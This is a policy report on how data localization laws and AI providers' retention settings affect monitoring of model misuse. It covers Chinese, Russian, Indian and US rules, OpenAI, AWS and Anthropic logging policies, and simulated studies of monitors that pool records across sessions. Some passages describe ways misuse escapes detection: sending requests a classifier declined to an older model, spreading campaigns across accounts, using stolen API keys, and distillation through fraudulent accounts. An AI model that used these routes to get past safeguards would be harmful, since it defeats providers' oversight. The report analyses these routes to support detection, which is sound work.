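### China

China regulates data exports mainly through three laws. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and large banks, to store personal data and "important data" in China and to pass a government security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The Data Security Law of 2021 extends controls on important data to other companies. "Important data" broadly covers data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, governs personal data. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 raise fines and widen the law's reach abroad,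 according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith notes that they keep the local storage requirement.

For companies outside critical infrastructure, the requirements depend on how much data they have exported since 1 January of the current year, under thresholds that date from March 2024.

| Data exported | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive data of fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three export procedures |
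| Non-sensitive data of 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive data of fewer than 10,000 | A standard contract filed with the regulator, or certification |
| Anything above those limits, or any important data | A government security assessment |

A popular chatbot would soon need the security assessment, because Chinese law treats data about health, finances and religious belief as sensitive, and people mention all three in their prompts. The regulator clarified in early 2026 that once a company crosses the limit, the assessment also covers the data it was sending under a standard contract or certification, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026). In the assessment, the regulator considers whether the transfer is necessary, how well the recipient's country protects data, and the risks to national security. An American company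 that wants to search Chinese users' prompts for signs of state espionage would probably have difficulty meeting the national security criterion.

Keeping the log in Shanghai would not avoid these rules. Del Giovane and colleagues explain that China counts viewing or retrieving data from abroad as an outbound transfer, so a reviewer in Dublin who opened the log would be exporting it. Certification is also awkward for misuse monitoring because the company must tell people about the transfer and obtain their separate consent, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), and a fraudster can refuse.

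China exempts transfers that are necessary for a contract with the individual, or to protect life, health or property in an emergency. Draft rules for small companies would largely repeat these exemptions, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The contract exemption might cover sending a question to a model abroad for an answer but, as under the GDPR, it probably wouldn't cover a 30-day log. Companies in some free-trade zones can export data more easily if it is not on the zone's "negative list". How much this helps depends on the industry and the data, according to China Briefing's *How to Leverage China's FTZ Data Export Negative Lists* (2026).

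China enforces these rules against its own companies too. It fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for illegally exporting personal data, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026).

Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) also limits how a company can report misuse it finds. Nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese authorities' approval. Earlier drafts applied only when the foreign agency had asked for the data. The final text dropped that condition, so it also covers information that a company volunteers, according to Global Law Office (2021). A multinational's security team in Shanghai that found evidence of a planned cyberattack in a local log would need approval before sending the log to the FBI. The article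 does not cover a log that an American provider already keeps in Virginia.

### Russia

Since 2015, Russia has required companies to use databases in Russia when they collect its citizens' personal data. Until 2025, companies commonly recorded the data in Russia first and then copied it to a global system.

Since 1 July 2025, Russian law has forbidden companies to use foreign databases to record or store personal data when they collect it. The previous text required them to use Russian databases for these tasks, according to a side-by-side comparison by the law firm Lidings. The exceptions did not change. Another firm, Denuo, warns that passing data through a Russian database only to send it abroad may now be illegal.

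Lawyers disagree about how much the new wording changes. On the broad reading described by EPAM Law (2025), a company could no longer keep a mirror of its Russian database abroad. On the narrow reading, little has changed, and a company can still export data after storing it in Russia, provided it first notifies the regulator, which can forbid the transfer. EPAM Law found no official guidance in April 2025, and it was unclear how much a company had to do in Russia before it could start exporting.

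A hosted chatbot would have trouble complying under either reading. If a user in Kazan types a name and address into a model that runs in Virginia, the first record of that data is abroad. Before it could consider central monitoring, the provider would need to record such data in a Russian database before it reached the model. EPAM Law thinks the ban may apply even to foreign companies with no presence in Russia. Fines reach 18 million roubles, according to Konsu Group. A large AI company could easily afford that, but Russia can also block the service.

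### India

Unlike China's laws, India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets companies send personal data abroad by default, unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025, and most of the duties for companies are due to start in May 2027. The rules let the government set conditions on making exported data available to a foreign state or its agencies. They also let it require the largest data users, which it designates individually, to keep specified kinds of data in India. A foreign provider can therefore monitor most Indian prompts centrally, but a government notice could change that without a new act.

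The act also has an exemption that suits misuse monitoring better than anything in the GDPR. Most of the act's duties, including its transfer restrictions, do not apply when a company processes personal data to prevent, detect or investigate an offence or another breach of Indian law. A provider could rely on this exemption when it investigates a fraud ring. It is less certain that a provider could rely on it to search everybody's prompts, since most users have done nothing wrong. The exemption also would not cover behaviour that only breaks the provider's own usage policy.

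Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store all their payment data only in India, with an exception for the foreign part of an international payment. They may process a payment abroad, but must delete the data there and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. If a payment company put transaction records into prompts, a classifier in Singapore could therefore check them, but keeping them in a log there for 30 days would break the rule. In 2021, the bank enforced the rule by stopping Mastercard from taking on new customers in India for almost a year.

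### Vietnam

Vietnam has replaced most of its data rules since 2025. Its Data Law took effect on 1 July 2025 and adds checks before companies export data that the government classes as "important" or "core". The Personal Data Protection Law followed on 1 January 2026. It requires a company that sends personal data abroad, or uses a foreign platform to process data it collected in Vietnam, to file an impact assessment with the Ministry of Public Security within 60 days of the first transfer. The company doesn't have to wait for approval, so central monitoring can begin at once, but the ministry can later halt the transfers if they threaten national security. Fines for breaking the transfer rules can reach 5% of the previous year's revenue.

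Vietnam's new Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 July 2026, combines two older laws and keeps a duty to store certain user data in the country. A 2022 decree under the previous law applied this duty to a foreign company only if someone had used its service to break the cybersecurity law and the company had failed to cooperate with the ministry. The company then had to keep the data in Vietnam for at least two years, but the decree did not forbid a second copy elsewhere. The storage duty therefore does more to give police access to data than to obstruct central monitoring. According to the US trade report, Vietnam now also counts cloud computing as a telecommunications service, which brings security and notification duties for foreign providers.

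### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia began enforcing its Personal Data Protection Law in September 2024. A company may send personal data abroad for certain purposes if the transfer does not harm national security, is limited to the minimum data necessary, and keeps the data adequately protected. As in Europe, the company can use standard contractual clauses, and it must assess the risks before exporting sensitive data continuously or on a large scale.

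One of the permitted purposes is processing that enables a company to carry out its activities, including "central management operations". A provider could plausibly argue that this phrase covers a single global misuse team, so the Saudi law is less restrictive of central monitoring than its position in the counts suggests. Stricter rules apply to government data. According to the US trade report, the Saudi telecoms regulator can require cloud companies to install and maintain government filtering software.

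### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

The United States restricts access to Americans' data based on who receives it. The Justice Department's rule, 28 CFR Part 202, implements Executive Order 14117 and has been in force since 8 April 2025. Mondaq describes the order as a shift towards stricter controls by a country that had traditionally promoted free data flows.

The rule names six countries of concern: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also restricts "covered persons", who include people living mainly in those countries, companies at least half owned by their governments or by other covered persons, and foreign employees and contractors of such companies wherever they work. It applies when the data passes a set volume within a year, which is more than 10,000 Americans for health or financial data and more than 100,000 for combinations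 of identifiers, such as an email address linked to a device number. The rule still covers data that is encrypted or has names replaced with codes.

A large chatbot's log would easily exceed these limits. The provider may hire a covered person, or sign a contract with a covered company, only if it follows government security requirements that stop them from seeing readable data about identifiable people. A reviewer needs readable text, so a provider can't in practice have Americans' prompts reviewed in Shenzhen or Moscow. It could use a contractor in Manila, unless a Chinese company owned half of it. A Chinese citizen who lives in Manila and works for a Philippine company can normally read the prompts, because citizenship alone does not decide the matter, as it can under the US rules on military technology.

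The rule lets an American provider pool its own records but limits where it can hire cheap reviewers. It also makes joint monitoring with a Chinese AI company very difficult if that company would see Americans' prompts.

### Laws that require companies to keep logs

Some countries restrict data exports and also require companies to keep records, which makes zero data retention harder. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must also act, keep a record and report the activity to the authorities. Russia requires registered messaging services to keep the content of users' messages for up to six months. Mexico requires telecoms companies to keep communications records for 12 months in a system that the authorities can search in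 real time, but does not specify where the records must be stored.

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required companies since 2022 to keep logs of their computer systems for 180 days and to report serious incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. The order refers to keeping the logs in India, but the agency's guidance allows storage abroad if the company can produce them promptly. The logs are mainly technical records, such as firewall connections, so an AI provider could comply without keeping prompts.

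India's 2025 data protection rules go further by requiring companies, from May 2027, to keep the personal data they process, along with related traffic data and logs, for at least a year. This is so the government can obtain them for purposes such as national security. The duty falls on the company that decides how to use the data, even when a supplier processes it. An Indian insurer that uses a model under zero data retention may therefore have to keep its own copy of prompts containing personal data. That copy could help an investigation, but this duty does not entitle the AI provider to search it.

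### Which laws affect the leading US models

China and Russia have the strictest general localization laws, but these laws matter least to the leading American providers because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models in Russia or mainland China. In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped serving companies worldwide that are more than half owned by Chinese groups. People in both countries still reach American models through foreign accounts and software that hides their location. Providers already hold the records of that activity outside China and Russia, so localization laws there do little to stop investigations such as OpenAI's into accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, which it banned.

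Chinese law still affects multinational customers. Suppose a German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary sends customer complaints to Munich, where an employee pastes them into Claude. The subsidiary has exported personal data. If it relied on China's standard contract to do so, the Munich office may pass the data to Anthropic only under further conditions, which can include the customers' separate consent. The carmaker may then ask for zero data retention or keep Chinese data away from American models.

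India matters more because it is one of the largest markets for both ChatGPT and Claude. Its general law currently barely restricts central monitoring, but its payment rule rules out keeping logs abroad for an important group of business customers. OpenAI lets approved customers store their content in India, which may be enough for those that only need local storage, but it does not promise to run its models there. It offers local processing in the United Arab Emirates for a few models, with extra approval. It sells its models in Vietnam and Saudi Arabia but has no storage region in either, so customers there depend on the conditions for exporting data.

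Elsewhere, closed rules mostly affect governments, banks and hospitals. Bolivia, for instance, will require public bodies to store non-public data inside the country by 2030, and Pakistan's financial regulators bar banks from running their core systems on foreign clouds. Cloud companies told Del Giovane and colleagues that localization also makes it harder to share "threat data", the technical traces that identify an attack. These companies have a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, but their claim holds where a law covers these traces as well as the customer's text. A ministry that cannot send its prompts abroad may also run an open-weight model on its own servers, where the developer cannot monitor it.

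## How residency and retention settings change what providers can see

An insurer in Tokyo that builds a claims assistant on OpenAI's API may promise its policyholders to keep their data in Japan, whether or not a law requires it. OpenAI will store the data there only if it approves the insurer for one of its abuse-monitoring controls and the insurer signs an amendment to the retention terms. The same conditions apply in every region outside the United States. Both controls that qualify in Japan keep prompts and outputs out of the 30-day abuse-monitoring log, so OpenAI can't look back at what the insurer's users typed, even though the insurer asked only about where its data is stored.

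A customer that chooses the US region can keep the ordinary log. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, though it would make sense if OpenAI reviews its logs centrally and doesn't want to set up a separate log in each region.

### What OpenAI can still see

Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention (ZDR) differ mainly in what OpenAI stores outside the log it keeps for catching misuse. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves the rest of the product unchanged, so the customer can use features that save conversations. ZDR turns off some of that saving, but OpenAI still stores uploaded files, fine-tuning data and saved conversations if the customer uses the features that need them. OpenAI may therefore hold a good deal of a customer's text that never enters the log.

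Under either control, OpenAI still has:

- each request while it is processing it;
- perhaps the classifiers' results, since the controls exclude customer content and OpenAI describes these results as metadata derived from content;
- account details, billing records, usage statistics and support requests, which OpenAI may store in other countries;
- images that its classifiers flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

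Suppose the police tell OpenAI that somebody used the insurer's account three weeks ago to write phishing emails. OpenAI could find the account, its usage statistics and possibly a record that a classifier had flagged something, but it couldn't read the emails. OpenAI makes customers with these controls responsible for making sure their users follow its policies, so the investigation would depend on whether the insurer had kept its own copy of the emails.

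Japan is also one of seven regions where OpenAI promises local storage but not local processing, along with Australia, Canada, India, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. OpenAI promises local processing only in the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. If the Tokyo insurer chooses ZDR, it gets little from the residency promise, because OpenAI stores hardly any of its content and may still run the model in another country. For models released since 5 March 2026, OpenAI charges 10% extra for residency.

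The business and education versions of ChatGPT have a similar limit. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* promises eligible customers in the three processing regions that the model will run on chips in their region. Other steps, such as extracting text from an uploaded PDF, may happen elsewhere. The promise also excludes logins, metadata and logs without content, so it doesn't stop OpenAI from comparing sign-ins worldwide, even when conversations stay in separate regions.

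### How OpenAI can restore part of the record

Customers who choose Europe can also meet OpenAI's conditions with two newer settings that keep some content. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps content in an encrypted log on its own infrastructure for automated review, and staff may read it only if the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI keeps only content its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and staff may read it. OpenAI can therefore now review content from some customers who choose Europe. In OpenAI's other regions outside the United States, only Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR qualify.

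OpenAI can also impose the newer settings. It reserves the right, after warning a customer in writing, to make a model ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for that customer. It can impose Safety Retention only if it considers this "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity".

How well this works depends on who is responsible for the misuse. If a thief has stolen the insurer's API key, OpenAI can warn the insurer and start keeping flagged requests without alerting the thief. If the customer is the attacker, the written warning gives the customer time to move to another provider. In both cases OpenAI keeps only later requests, because it has already discarded the earlier ones.

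### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Microsoft keeps its logs and reviewers regional, so a French company can have local storage without giving up logging or human review. The company can choose a "Global" deployment, a standard deployment, which stays in its geography, or a "DataZone" deployment, which can use any location in the EU. The log stays in the same place whichever option the company chooses.

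Microsoft lets some customers opt out of having their prompts stored for human review. "Managed" customers, generally large ones with their own Microsoft account team, can apply for this option, called modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it no longer has a record of their prompts to review, though AI models may still check prompts and outputs as they pass through. The customer can prove to an auditor that storage is off, because its Azure account then shows a setting called "ContentLogging" with the value "false".

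If automated checks suggest severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access. It may also ask the customer to turn human review back on, to reduce the risk of further restrictions. Unlike OpenAI, which can withdraw an exemption itself, Microsoft asks for the customer's agreement, but a company that relies on Azure would find it hard to refuse.

Microsoft doesn't give OpenAI access to Azure customers' prompts, even when they use an OpenAI model, so OpenAI can't keep monitoring an attacker who moves to Azure.

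Amazon lets customers set a retention mode for a whole Bedrock account or a single project. The June 2026 version of AWS's *Data retention* describes three main modes. Under "none", AWS stores and shares nothing. Under "default", AWS follows the model's retention rule and may keep data to prevent abuse, but the model's maker doesn't receive it. Under "provider_data_share", AWS may keep the data and share it with the maker if the model requires that.

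Each model on Bedrock accepts only certain data retention modes, and Bedrock blocks requests made under any other mode. A bank can ban retention across all its accounts, but it then loses access to any model that requires logging. This restriction prevents gaps in the logs of the most closely monitored models.

AWS and Microsoft also differ in where they store retained text when they process a request abroad. If a Bedrock customer lets AWS route requests between regions, AWS stores the retained text from covered Claude models in the region that processed the request, whereas Microsoft keeps its log in the customer's geography. This difference could determine whether a company subject to a localization law may use the service.

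Google Cloud also sells Claude. Customers there must turn on retention to use covered models, and the retained data stays in Google Cloud, according to Anthropic. A customer that uses both Gemini and Claude may face two retention periods from one supplier, because Google keeps its Gemini API logs for longer.

| Service | Storage of monitoring records | Processing | Human review | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
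| OpenAI API, US region | United States, up to 30 days | United States | Flagged content | By approval |
| OpenAI API, Europe | No content, flagged content only, or an encrypted log, depending on the setting | Europe | Flagged content under Safety Retention; suspected child abuse images under every setting | Customer must use one of four settings |
| OpenAI API, storage-only regions | No content in the log | Possibly elsewhere | Suspected child abuse images | Compulsory |
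| OpenAI models on Azure | Customer's geography | One geography, a zone or worldwide | Microsoft employees, based in the European Economic Area for deployments there | By approval; automated checks can continue |
| Covered Claude models on Bedrock, June 2026 | Region that processed the request | Chosen region, or several if the customer allows it | Flagged content | By approval from AWS and Anthropic |
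| Covered Claude models on Google Cloud | Google Cloud | Google Cloud | Flagged content, unless the customer uses customer-held monitoring | Eligible customers |

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped allowing zero data retention (ZDR) for its strongest models. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to approved partners. It required 30 days of data retention for both models on every platform. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their chats. The rule affected businesses that had used Claude under ZDR, either directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

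Anthropic wanted to keep logs even on customers that seldom plan cyberattacks, such as banks and hospitals, because some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from such customers, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It also wanted the logs to reduce false alarms, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* reports. Anthropic's staff could not read the logs by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open flagged conversations, and each access left a record that the reviewers could not alter.

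The rule changed Bedrock most. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* explains that AWS had kept prompts for all earlier Claude models inside its own systems, and that many companies had approved Bedrock for that reason. Fable 5 could be used only in "provider_data_share" mode, and AWS warned customers that their data would leave AWS's security boundary. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model makers.

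Farris also criticised AWS for launching the new setting in the same minute as the models, without notice to security teams, and for recording changes to it under a different event source from ordinary Bedrock activity. A company's monitoring tools could therefore miss an employee turning it on.

Customers who chose the mode acknowledged to AWS that they were "instructing us to retain and share data with model providers". This wording supports treating the customer as the data controller, but the customer could only accept Anthropic's purpose and retention period or do without the model.

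The two companies also described the flow of data differently. In June AWS wrote that it shared prompts and outputs with Anthropic. By July Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers that retained data "stays in AWS", and that wording is still on its current page. A European company has to know which description is right, because it must tell people who receives their data and ensure that any transfer is lawful.

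Even with data sharing, Anthropic's record was incomplete. When Fable 5's safety classifiers declined a request, the customer could send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. AWS did not share Opus's answer with Anthropic, so Anthropic could have a suspicious request on file without knowing what answer the customer received.

On 10 June, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new retention terms. Microsoft was concerned about customer data and confidential information. At the same time, it was offering the model to its own customers through Foundry, its platform for AI models.

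Two days later, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US government export-control directive. Bedrock customers had had access for three days. Fable 5 has since returned to general availability.

In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike its retention rule and that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it, according to Axios. On 19 August OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, its system for monitoring without keeping customers' prompts. Reuters reported the next day that Anthropic would still require 30 days of retention but would let business customers hold the data themselves. Reuters's source said that Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers, so OpenAI's announcement can't have been the only cause.

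On 1 September Anthropic announced this design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and gave eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the design was ready. Business customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

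Customers may use the temporary exception only for their own internal business applications, though certain products built on Claude may offer it to their business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic can withdraw it at any time, including in response to misuse. The restriction to internal use probably lowers the risk, because a company knows its own employees better than it knows the public.

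Still, the exception recreated the gap that the June rule had closed. In its September announcement, Anthropic defended the need for a stored record while letting some customers run the same models without one. It evidently decided to accept the risk for a few months from customers it had selected.

On 23 November, Bonifacic reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers (*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026). The system is in public beta. Who monitors a customer's use of Claude depends partly on where the customer bought it. For Claude on Bedrock and on Google's managed service, Amazon and Google run the monitoring themselves and the data stays in their environments, according to Pogorelec (*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, 2026). Support for Microsoft's Foundry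 is still to come.

### What the law forbade and what customers had promised

The GDPR has no general ban on keeping prompts for 30 days, and it protects personal data, which much proprietary code doesn't contain. Some accounts of the dispute still treated Anthropic's log as illegal for regulated companies. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) wrote that banks, health care providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, but cited no provision. A narrower objection based on Article 9's limits on sensitive data would have been stronger.

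American health care law did not forbid keeping data for 30 days either. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* lists several services that hospitals can use for patient data, and all the ones that offer covered models keep data for that long. The agreement also covers hospitals that use the ordinary API with zero data retention (ZDR), but they can't use covered models without special permission. Such a hospital was therefore kept from using Fable 5 by its preference for ZDR, not by HIPAA.

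Hospitals that used Bedrock had a better legal objection. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who said their organisation had a business associate agreement with AWS but none with Anthropic. Anthropic's own agreement doesn't apply to services bought through another company's cloud. If AWS passed patient data to Anthropic without such an agreement, the disclosure could breach HIPAA. A further contract would meet HIPAA's requirement, but the companies had not yet signed one.

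Farris also raised the CLOUD Act, which already applied to AWS and does not prohibit a European company from using Anthropic. The log gave American courts more data to demand, so European customers had to include that risk in their transfer assessments, but the risk didn't automatically rule out the model.

Many of the other obstacles came from contracts. InfoQ lists the work a European company would face if Anthropic became a sub-processor, including amending data protection agreements, adding Anthropic to its list of suppliers and rechecking its legal basis. The GDPR requires some of this work, but a company can use the model once it is done. Promises are harder to change when a company has made them to all its customers. Snowflake, which stores and analyses other companies' data, told Anthropic that it promises every customer to keep their data confidential.

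Internal policy accounts for another part of the resistance. A German user quoted by InfoQ called the rule a "deal breaker" for their company and probably for many others in Europe, but didn't name a law. Microsoft limited its employees' access before its lawyers had finished reading the terms. A company can sensibly wait for legal advice, because it can't recall a confidential document once another company has logged it, but waiting doesn't mean its lawyers have found a legal prohibition.

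Customers praised Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a remedy that keeps the records but puts them under the customer's control. This also suggests that most customers were not objecting to logging itself. But the praise appeared in Anthropic's own announcement, so it is weak evidence about companies that still refuse.

German professional secrecy is the hardest case to classify. Gosign, a German technology vendor, considers Fable 5 unusable for client secrets under section 203 of the Criminal Code, regardless of the contract, because the model's terms require data to be logged for 30 days and shared with Anthropic. Section 203 sets no retention period, so whether a firm can use the model depends on whether the log is necessary to provide the service. Since September, Anthropic has offered the same model to some customers without keeping its own log, and a firm eligible for that version would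 find it harder to show that the log is necessary.

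## What detection loses when records are split

Data residency, zero data retention (ZDR) and sales through several cloud companies all divide or delete records that a provider could otherwise compare (see "How residency and retention settings change what providers can see"). More misuse goes unnoticed as a result when it is hard to recognize from a single request. A provider needs little else to recognize a request for a nerve agent recipe as misuse. One request to make a message to a stranger sound warmer is very little evidence of misuse, but sixty such requests, for sixty strangers, may indicate a romance scam.

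### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a classifier gives every request a suspicion score. Ordinary requests average zero, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and requests from a fraud campaign average 0.5. A single score can't separate the two, because about 31% of ordinary requests also score above 0.5.

The provider now adds up the scores of 64 requests from the campaign, for an expected total of 32. The random variation partly cancels out, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of requests, to 8. Dividing 32 by 8 gives an expected pooled score of 4. In general, n requests that each shift the score by d standard deviations have an expected pooled score of d × √n, so the provider needs four times as many requests to double the pooled score. With an alarm at 3, the provider catches the campaign about 84% of the time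 and raises a false alarm for about 0.13% of innocent groups of 64 requests.

If the same requests are split evenly among four stores that the provider cannot compare, each store holds 16 of them and its expected score is only 2. Any of the four stores can also produce a false alarm, so the provider has to set each store's alarm threshold higher, at about 3.4, to keep the overall false alarm rate at 0.13%. Each store then has an 8% chance of catching the campaign, and the chance that at least one does is about 29%.

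| How the provider holds the 64 requests | Expected score | Alarm | Overall false-alarm rate | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool | 4 | 3 | 0.13% | 84% |
| Four equal stores | 2 in each | 3.4 | 0.13% | 29% |
| Four equal stores, alarms left at 3 | 2 in each | 3 | 0.54% | 50% |
| Four stores, with 49 requests in one and 5 in each of the others | 3.5 in the largest | 3.4 | 0.13% | 56% |
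| Four stores, with all 64 requests in one | 4 in that store | 3.4 | 0.13% | 73% |
| No history, so each request is judged alone | 0.5 for each | 4.1 | 0.13% | 1% |

Dividing the requests equally among four stores weakens detection more than any other four-way split. Detection suffers less when more of the requests land in one store. In this example, keeping no history is far more damaging than splitting it, because the classifier never has more than one weak clue at a time.

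The calculation also optimistically assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. A classifier that treats any mention of bank transfers as suspicious will make the same mistake on every request from an accountant, and adding up the scores won't cancel it. If any two scores have a correlation of 0.05, the expected pooled score falls from 4 to about 2, and the chance of detection falls to about 15%. Splitting the records four ways lowers that chance to roughly 10%, so pooling still helps, but much less than it would if the errors were independent.

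The provider must also know which requests belong together. If it mixes the campaign's 64 requests with 192 ordinary ones, the expected score falls to 2 even though all the requests are in one pool. A central log is therefore of limited use unless account details or similarities in the text link the requests.

Recovering the lost evidence does not require the stores to exchange any text. If each store could send its score, with some way to tell that the four scores concern the same campaign, the provider could add the scores, divide by two and get back to an expected score of 4.

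### Simulated attacks with and without history

Two experiments from 2026 tested how much access to related records helps a monitor. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) studied a single user who seeks the parts of a phishing kit or a firebomb in separate sessions. They compared three monitors on 336 scenarios, which also included harmless conversations.

The first monitor judged each session alone and found 44.6% of the attacks. The second gave a model the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history and found 72.0%. The third, Magnet, checked which components of a known attack each session had produced, added them to a running checklist for that user, and found 75.0%. Around 95% of each monitor's flags were correct, so the two that used the user's history did not catch more attacks by flagging many more innocent users.

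Magnet's checklist contains no conversation text. If it worked as well on real traffic as in its evaluation, a 30-day log of everyone's full prompts would be harder to justify under the GDPR's necessity test, though a human reviewer would still want to read the text before banning somebody. However, Magnet's evaluation covered only two kinds of harm, and experts had to list the components of each attack in advance. All of a user's activity also carried one user ID, so the result supports keeping a history for each user but doesn't show whether pooling data across accounts or countries would help.

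In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues came closer to measuring this loss. They simulated cyberattacks in which AI agents worked through several accounts, and hid them among harmless coding and web conversations. Their standard monitor scored one agent's conversation at a time. The pooled monitor also grouped similar conversations from different accounts and had a language model read the suspicious groups together.

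With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the pooled monitor caught 65.8% of the campaigns and the standard monitor caught 55%, both at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. To catch 85%, the pooled monitor interrupted 4.30% of harmless conversations and the standard monitor interrupted 9.01%. The pooled monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which matters because the damage in a cyberattack tends to come in the later stages.

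A gain of about 11 percentage points is much smaller than the 55-point gap in the worked example (84% versus 29%). One likely reason is that Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and some of those requests looked suspicious on their own. The monitor also had to work out which conversations belonged together, whereas in the example this is already known.

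Brown and colleagues found that the advantage was larger with only ten harmless conversations for each harmful one and narrowed as ordinary traffic grew. A large provider has far more ordinary traffic than their simulation. It would also struggle to accept their error rates, since 1.47% of a million harmless conversations is 14,700 wrongly interrupted users. But both monitors relied on a small model from 2025, and a newer one might do better with or without pooling.

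When ChatGPT answers a user, it can now draw on "safety summaries", which are short, temporary notes about warning signs in that user's previous conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports results from conversations written to imitate high-risk situations that develop across several chats. Safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

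OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. The update also included new training, so the summaries may not account for all of the improvement. Answering one troubled user more safely is also a different task from finding a fraud ring. OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity only as areas where it may try similar methods later.

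The test offers some evidence that short notes can preserve useful context. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score would matter more if a provider used such notes to close accounts.

### Espionage and fraud cases

Anthropic's threat reports describe real attacks but have no comparison group. The espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 is the most direct evidence that history helps detection. Attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world. According to Brown and colleagues, Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

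Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage used Claude to plan and run attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole mailboxes from makers of drone components and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic describes the attackers' work in detail but not which records led to their detection, so it is unclear whether a monitor limited to single sessions would have missed them.

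In another case, Anthropic suspects that the criminals belonged to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They took AI API keys from victims' software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A 30-day log could cover all of this activity, but under ZDR the provider would have no earlier prompts to examine.

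Anthropic (2025) described several fraud businesses that used Claude, including an online shop for stolen payment cards, a romance-scam bot and a service that created synthetic identities. Such a business sends many related requests over time, so a record of past requests should make it easier to recognise. But a bot's standing instructions may reveal its purpose in the first request.

These cases show that comparing records can reveal misuse, but not how often the comparison is necessary, because providers can report only the misuse they caught. Campaigns that left too little evidence are missing from the reports. The reports also leave out most crude requests that a classifier blocked at once, since few people would want to read about them. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found.

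Only one of the 2026 cases, an instance of model copying, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, for which the company made 30-day retention compulsory. In the other cases, attackers used older or weaker Claude models, which many businesses could still use under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic therefore caught these operations without a universal retention rule. This weakens the argument that providers must keep every customer's prompts, but only somewhat, because attackers who used ZDR accounts may have escaped notice. Anthropic attributes the absence of cyberattacks using its strongest models to their other safeguards, which greatly reduce what those models will do for an attacker.

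### Model copying through thousands of accounts

The clearest real example of a pattern spread across accounts is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

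| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding by agents, coordinating tools |

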